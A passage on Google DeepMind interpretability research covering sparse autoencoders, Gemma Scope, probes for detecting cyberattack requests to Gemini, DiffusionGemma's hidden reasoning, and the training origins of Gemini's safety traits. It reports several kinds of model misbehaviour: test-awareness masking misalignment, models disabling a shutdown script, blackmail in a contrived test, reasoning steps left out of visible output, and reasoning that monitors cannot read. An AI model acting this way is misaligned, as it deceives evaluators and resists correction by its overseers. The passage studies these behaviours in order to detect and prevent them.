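$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

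Here $z_i$ is the encoder's value for feature $i$, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often that value falls at the threshold. $I_i$ is the reconstruction error that dropping the feature would add, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that dropping it would remove. If dropping borderline uses of the feature would add less error than $\lambda$, training raises the threshold and removes them. If it would add more, training lowers the threshold. In practice, the calculation uses only values in a narrow window around the threshold.

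The team compared the designs on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 features each. At any given sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs. They also matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs, an OpenAI design that keeps only the $K$ largest values. Five people rated 405 features and found all three designs similarly interpretable. The team called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" and warned that it was unclear whether reconstruction accuracy and interpretability ratings predict how useful an SAE will be.

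### Gemma Scope

Training SAEs for a whole model was too expensive for most researchers outside large companies. Earlier projects on modern models had usually covered a single layer, and several had used private models that outsiders could not study. In August 2024 the team released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a free collection of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. Each layer of the two smaller models has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

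The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The smallest have about 16,000 features and the largest about a million. Together, the SAEs in the main set have more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Training took over 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 million gigabytes of activations to disk.

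Lieberum led the evaluations and writing, and did much of the work to speed up training. Rajamanoharan led the training, Conmy led the release of the code and weights, and Smith wrote the tutorial. Kramár had written much of the underlying software, and Nanda drew up a list of open problems for outside researchers.

One of those problems was *feature splitting*. A single feature in a small SAE often becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Lieberum and colleagues thought the sparsity penalty might encourage large SAEs to learn common combinations of features they already had, instead of new features. The numerical example above shows how this could happen, because the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the lowest penalty whether it represents one concept in the model or two separate concepts that happen to be active at once.

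### Smith's doubts about features

Smith was working on SAEs when he wrote *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay giving his own views, not the team's. He accepts that models represent many features as directions, for which there is a lot of evidence. But he doubts the stronger view that everything in a model's computation consists of such directions and that each one means something a person can understand in isolation. If that were true, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely, and researchers could make it safe by checking the list for dangerous entries. Smith suspected that few researchers would defend this view outright, but that a lot of SAE research relied on it.

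He gives several reasons for doubt:

- **There may be no natural list of simple concepts.** "Dog" seems simple, but it could equally be a combination of breeds, and nothing settles whether a model should have one feature for dogs, one for greyhounds or both.
- **A longer list may explain less.** Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, which takes six features. A large SAE could learn nine, one for each coloured shape, and so hide the simpler structure.
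- **Some parts of a computation have no meaning in isolation.** A program that repeats a step may keep count of the repetitions. The count matters, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so studying the texts that activate it would reveal little.
- **A model may know something without representing it.** Borrowing an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith suggests that a chess-playing system could move its knights correctly through a collection of habits, with no feature anywhere for the rule.

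Even when a feature is clear, the main question may still be how the model computes it. A model with a feature for Arabic text might just detect the alphabet, or it might respond to grammar, which would be much harder to explain.

These arguments show that the strong hypothesis could fail, but not how often it does in real models. SAEs could still be useful even so, as Smith himself says, because an incomplete list of features may help with a particular job. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

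### SAEs against simple probes

The team tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to know whether a detector would still work on prompts that differed from its training examples. This matters because people who misuse a model will not make only the requests its developers anticipated.

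SAEs had a plausible advantage here. A detector trained on raw activations may pick up accidental patterns in its examples, such as a particular writing style. If an SAE has isolated a feature for harmful intent, a detector built on that feature should be less affected by such patterns. The baseline was a *linear probe*, which only checks whether a weighted sum of the raw activations passes a threshold.

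The SAEs did worse than the linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute. Smith and colleagues announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now, partly because of this result.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a broader study, had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. Kantamneni and Engels, who were both at MIT and contributed equally, wrote it with Rajamanoharan, Tegmark and Nanda. They looked for conditions in which probes trained on SAE features would beat ordinary ones, concentrating on cases where ordinary probes might struggle: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

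SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on some individual datasets. To test whether this made them a useful addition, the researchers built systems that could use both kinds of probe. These did not consistently beat systems that used only ordinary probes. SAEs also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods.

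The researchers had been more hopeful in an earlier post. In a follow-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the new results "substantially more negative". SAEs had repeatedly seemed to help, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers searched hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, so they are less likely to have given SAEs too little chance.

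The follow-up post also suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor predictor of performance on useful tasks. This weakens the case for the Gated and JumpReLU designs, whose main measured advantage was in reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, gives stronger evidence for the same point by testing four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

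However, both probing studies tested SAEs on a task that favours competing methods. Probing requires labelled examples of a property that someone has already thought of, and a method trained to detect that one property unsurprisingly beats a general-purpose dictionary. The results are much weaker evidence about how well SAEs find properties that nobody thought to look for.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the remaining uses

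The team kept working on SAEs, and in December 2025 it released a larger collection for the newer Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection. McDougall did most of the work, including releasing the code and weights, and led the writing. He built on Lieberum and Varma's earlier training software, Rajamanoharan's JumpReLU design and Smith's tutorial. Nanda advised the project.

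| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B and 9B, with partial coverage of 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | A few SAEs for the 9B model | All five sizes |
| Features per SAE | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 or 262,000 in every layer, and up to 1 million in four layers of each model |
| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
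| Tools that span several layers | None | Crosscoders for every size, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest |

The biggest change is the emphasis on *transcoders*. An SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, again using only a few features. It can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation, which helps researchers study circuits. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another becomes a simple multiplication that they can trace from layer to layer. Many of the new transcoders also have a *skip connection*, a direct linear route from input to output. This improved accuracy by handling the simple part of the MLP's work and leaving the features to describe the rest.

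The multi-layer tools are for features that span several layers of a model, which separate SAEs may each capture only in part. In a test on one prompt, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than ordinary transcoders to account for the same share of the model's prediction.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on SAEs is no longer a priority for the team, though the team hoped that others would find the tools useful. McDougall and colleagues were "less excited" about new SAE designs, the subject of the team's two main SAE papers of 2024. They were more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in practical jobs such as debugging strange behaviour. Their suggestions included finding out why jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) succeed, detecting what fine-tuning has changed, and checking whether a model has hidden goals. They also asked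 for tests against simple baselines, the kind of test that had changed the team's opinion of SAEs.

Most of these jobs involve exploring a model without knowing what one will find, and a ready-made dictionary has an advantage over a probe for that. The same is true of exploring large collections of text, and Smith co-supervised a project, published in December 2025, that used SAEs to analyse text data. An SAE's features have to pick out real patterns in the text for this use, but they don't have to describe the model completely.

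### Goodfire's case for neurons

All this work assumed that neurons were too tangled to interpret directly. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including former Google DeepMind researcher Thomas McGrath, challenged that assumption with experiments on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. So a neuron's weak and often puzzling activations matter little, and researchers can concentrate on the strong ones. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted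 from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

Cammarata, who co-wrote that paper, goes further in his own essay, arguing that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an image model with design flaws, and after ordinary improvements at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function when they fire strongly in a given direction, positive or negative. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one function.

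If this is right, the original case for SAEs is much weaker. Researchers could study the model's own parts without training a second network or losing information in its reconstructions. The approach also avoids one of Smith's objections, because Tigges and colleagues define a neuron mainly by its role in circuits and only secondarily by the texts that activate it.

The evidence does not yet support a claim that strong. Distinguishing text that strongly activates a neuron from random text is a fairly easy test, and 7.8% of a large model's neuron activations is still far more to read than the 16 or so features of a good SAE. Neurons also exist only inside the MLPs, so reading the residual stream still requires an SAE, a probe or something similar. Neurons would also have to pass the test that SAEs failed, since a neuron with a clear description may still be worse than a linear probe at detecting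 harmful requests.

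## Practical safety work on Gemini, 2025 and 2026

The team concluded from its disappointing results with SAEs that it should start from a safety problem and use whatever method worked. It set out this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post that announced the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

### The argument for pragmatic interpretability

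The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted it as the model ran, a technique called *steering*. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers did this without understanding most of the model, and SAEs did no better than simple steering, which Nanda's team would not have predicted a year earlier.

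(The subtracted direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case the steering itself caused the bad behaviour. The team thought this unlikely, but gave it as an example of what researchers should check.)

Under the new approach, a project has a real goal, called its *North Star*, such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers. Researchers can rarely study that goal directly, because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can study in today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. They then start with the methods that take the least effort, such as reading the chain of thought, rewording the prompt, probing and steering. Projects that aim only at understanding also qualify, because correctly predicting the effect of an experiment counts as a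 proxy task. Researchers can also do open-ended exploration, but only for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks.

Proxy tasks can be misleading. For example, a lie detector that detects lies only when the model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss real deception.

The team's case against the older goal rested partly on its view of models' internal structure. It believed that models have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability's successes had come from the legible structure, and researchers had made little progress on the heuristics. The team did not rule out eventual progress, but it thought too much of the field was relying on it when AGI might arrive fairly soon and real models had begun to show worrying behaviour that researchers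 could study straight away.

### The dispute over ambition

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in the comments that choosing research for its expected impact steers people away from important science. Before Newton and Darwin had their theories, nobody could have said how those theories would change the world. Ngo also saw pragmatic interpretability as part of a wider retreat, in which safety researchers settle for small reductions in risk and stop trying to understand intelligence well enough to solve the problem, but he thought it more principled than his other examples of that retreat.

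Defenders of the approach replied that most progress is incremental, and that incremental work can greatly reduce the risk. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. The team had anticipated the objection to its approach and conceded that undirected science might well produce the biggest breakthroughs. Its members disagreed about how much undirected science to do, but the team expected researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it.

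Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post also from December 2025. He argued that a full understanding is most valuable when competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they may if a model is scheming. He also argued that a full understanding is more likely to remain useful for later models. The team would welcome an ambitious method that outperformed simple ones on a proxy task. However, a method that needs ten years to mature would fail that test until then, so the two sides disagree largely about how much time there is.

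Anthropic's interpretability team, long committed to the ambitious agenda, has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the past year the team had shifted its focus from fully understanding models to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring the written reasoning may catch less. Another was the need to investigate the causes of a series of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems. The team still does basic science on how models think.

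Two leading teams have reached the same view, which is some evidence for pragmatism. But both belong to companies with urgent problems in their own models, and researchers elsewhere may reasonably choose differently. Nanda's team denied that it had changed course to prove its usefulness to Google.

### Scheming or confusion?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda had already worked this way in July 2025, when they investigated reports that models resist being shut down. In the test, a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal and learns that it will be shut down before it finishes them all. The terminal contains the shutdown script, which the model can disable. Some models disabled it even after being told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

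They first read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. It had been told both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. To test this explanation, they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini then complied every time, so they did not need to examine its activations.

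Palisade Research, a safety organisation, later found, however, that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team could not examine those models, but speculated that training on code had made them treat the script as a puzzle to solve.

In a companion post to its December argument, the Google DeepMind team called this kind of investigation the "science of misalignment". If a model adds a security flaw to important code, its developers should respond very differently depending on whether it was scheming or made a mistake. Explaining one incident is also much easier than proving that a model is safe in general. For long chains of thought, the team pointed to the MATS paper *Thought Anchors*, which treats each sentence as a step that depends on earlier ones. Researchers can estimate a step's importance by regenerating the reasoning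 many times from just before and just after it, then comparing how often the model gets the right answer.

A reliable deception detector would make such investigations easier, but testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argued that the field lacks such examples. It examined earlier experiments and new case studies, and concluded that the proposed workarounds are useful but probably insufficient. In the shutdown study, for example, researchers could easily have mislabelled Gemini's behaviour as scheming, and would then have scored a detector as correct for making the same mistake.

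### Probes for Gemini

Harmful requests are easier to label, because an expert can read a prompt and judge what it asks for. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes reuse activations that Gemini has already computed, whereas checking every request with a second language model might double the cost of running Gemini.

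The main difficulty was the length of prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several code repositories and a short request. Training a probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. So the researchers wanted a probe that could train on short prompts and still work on long ones.

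The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose ten tokens in a harmful request score 8, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a prompt of 50 tokens the average is 0.8, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses it. Using only the highest-scoring token solves this problem, but the probe may then wrongly flag a very long harmless prompt, which has many chances to contain one token with a high score.

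The design that the researchers selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is a weight the probe has learned to give to the tokens that matter. The full version does this ten times in parallel, with different weights and scores. In the example above, the ten harmful tokens fill one window, which scores 8 however long the prompt is.

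| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe (learned weights, no windows) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected design, with windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
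| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

In the weighted error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would annoy many users. A probe can therefore have a low weighted error and still miss a fair number of attacks. The selected probe missed 8.6% of attacks in short prompts.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, also produced a probe, with an error of 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues' results put Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro slightly ahead of one of their designs, although they write at one point that this design outperforms every language model they tested. Elsewhere they call the performance comparable, which is fairer, especially as the uncertainties are large.

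The best method combined a probe, which decides the clear cases, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decides the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. It had a lower error than Flash alone at around one-fiftieth of the cost. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. However, the new designs do little against attackers who adapt to them.

### DiffusionGemma and hidden reasoning

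Reading the chain of thought works because most language models write one token at a time, and any long reasoning has to pass through the text. DiffusionGemma, an open Google model, doesn't generate text this way. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) examines whether people can still follow its reasoning. Engels, McDougall and Chughtai were the main contributors, working with Google DeepMind's text diffusion team.

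DiffusionGemma writes a block of 256 tokens, called a canvas, all at once:

1. Fill the canvas with random tokens.
2. Run the model on the whole canvas. Every position can draw on every other, including later ones. The result is a set of probabilities for the token at each position.
3. Keep the tokens the model is fairly sure of and replace the others with random ones.
4. Repeat up to 48 times. If the answer needs more room, add the finished canvas to the prompt and start another.

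The model also passes a vector for each position from one step to the next:

$$\mathbf{s}_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\,\mathbf{e}_v$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the list of numbers that represents that token inside the model. If "cat" and "dog" are both likely, the vector is a blend of their two lists. People can read the canvas but not these vectors, so the model could in principle use them for reasoning that people can't see.

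The researchers measured the danger using *opaque serial depth*, which *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines. It is roughly the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out without passing through something a person can interpret. DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on if the vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the higher figure to about a third.

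In the next experiment, the researchers rebuilt each vector so that it carried information only about tokens with a probability above 3%. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it did not need anything else in the vectors. Most of these likely tokens were guesses about the final text. In 800 conversations, more than 85% of them matched or resembled a token that ended up at the same position or within ten places of it, even in the earliest steps.

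This standard is generous, because a token counted as similar if it was among the 50 nearest to the final one, so about a thousand tokens could match at any position. Common words would often match by chance, although most tokens would not. Performance also held up after the researchers removed so much information, which is stronger evidence.

They also tested *monitorability*, which is how well a second model can work out facts about DiffusionGemma's behaviour from what it writes. DiffusionGemma scored about the same as Gemma 4, but the comparison left out several datasets on which one of the models did not show enough of the relevant behaviour. The tests also required answers many canvases long, and DiffusionGemma writes its canvases in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens.

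The model's reasoning is harder to follow within a single canvas. When the researchers asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the model settled the approximate length after one step, before it settled the words. When asked to count the square numbers between 400 and 800 and give the answer first, it initially favoured 9, which is right only if 400 itself counts. It then filled in its reasoning further down the canvas and went back to change the answer to 8. Before the change, it had briefly kept two versions of the whole sentence as candidates, one with room for a two-digit answer. When writing code, it tended to settle the main logic before the variables and comments that come earlier in the program.

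One case matters more for safety because the finished text left out a step that the calculation relied on. DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some successful attempts, it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following terms, and only then replaced it. A monitor would have needed the intermediate canvases to see the 3. The researchers do not know how often the finished text omits a step in this way.

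Engels, McDougall and colleagues describe the model as not worrying in itself in their shorter account, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, and hope that developers will audit other new designs the same way. The good result may not carry over. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token representations, which keeps them close to readable text, but a different design or heavier training by trial and error could change that.

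If models start to reason in unreadable vectors, researchers will need tools that translate activations into words. Nanda has also been involved in work on these tools. Anthropic's *J-lens* lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Nanda's posts include a modification of it, the *R-lens*, which gives clearer results for the early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) built the same improvement into the J++ lens, Anthropic's next version of the J-lens.

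### Where Gemini's behaviour comes from

The team has also published at least five informal updates. In the second, it reported that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models. The third and fourth are about the stage of training that gives Gemini its safety-relevant behaviour. In the fifth, the team trained Gemini 3 Flash using methods adapted from two earlier papers.

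Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example responses, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards it for good results on tasks. RL is a plausible cause of bad behaviour because it can reward cheating. The team had already used language models to search Gemini 3 Pro's RL transcripts and found odd displays of emotion and signs that the model had detected that it was being tested.

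Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the third update, compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that the team gave only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pretraining. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers, cheating on programming problems, and responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The two versions of each model were very similar on nearly all of these tests.

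The team had not expected this. It concluded that SFT is a good stage for making Gemini safer, but warned that the finding may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

Removing bad examples from the SFT data, the obvious next step, often works surprisingly poorly. The fourth update, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, studies three Gemini traits to find out why: expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong, sometimes refusing to accept that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

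The team compared Gemini with Olmo 3, an open model that lacked these traits. It trained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, changing only which *teacher* model had written the responses. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but largely disappeared with the original responses or new ones by Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. So these two traits came mostly from the teacher. Negative emotion fell with the Olmo prompts whichever model wrote the responses, which suggests a different cause.

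This complicates the third update's finding. If a teacher model acquired a trait through RL and passed it on through its responses, SFT would wrongly appear to be the trait's origin.

The team then narrowed down which responses mattered, using what it compared to activation patching, with training data in place of activations. For date confusion, it singled out the 734 prompts for which either model's response mentioned a date:

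| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | Yes |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it readily role-plays, and that it learns this readiness from its teacher. Blackmail also spread more easily than date confusion. Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts, in which one of the models had refused a request, were enough to increase blackmail.

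Deleting the bad examples failed because the model then had no examples of how to answer those prompts, so it applied related behaviour learned from the rest of the data. The team could not tell whether the model was inferring a whole personality from the remaining responses or copying milder examples that the filter had missed. Either way, a developer who wants to remove such a trait will probably do better to replace the bad responses with those of a model that doesn't have it than to delete them.
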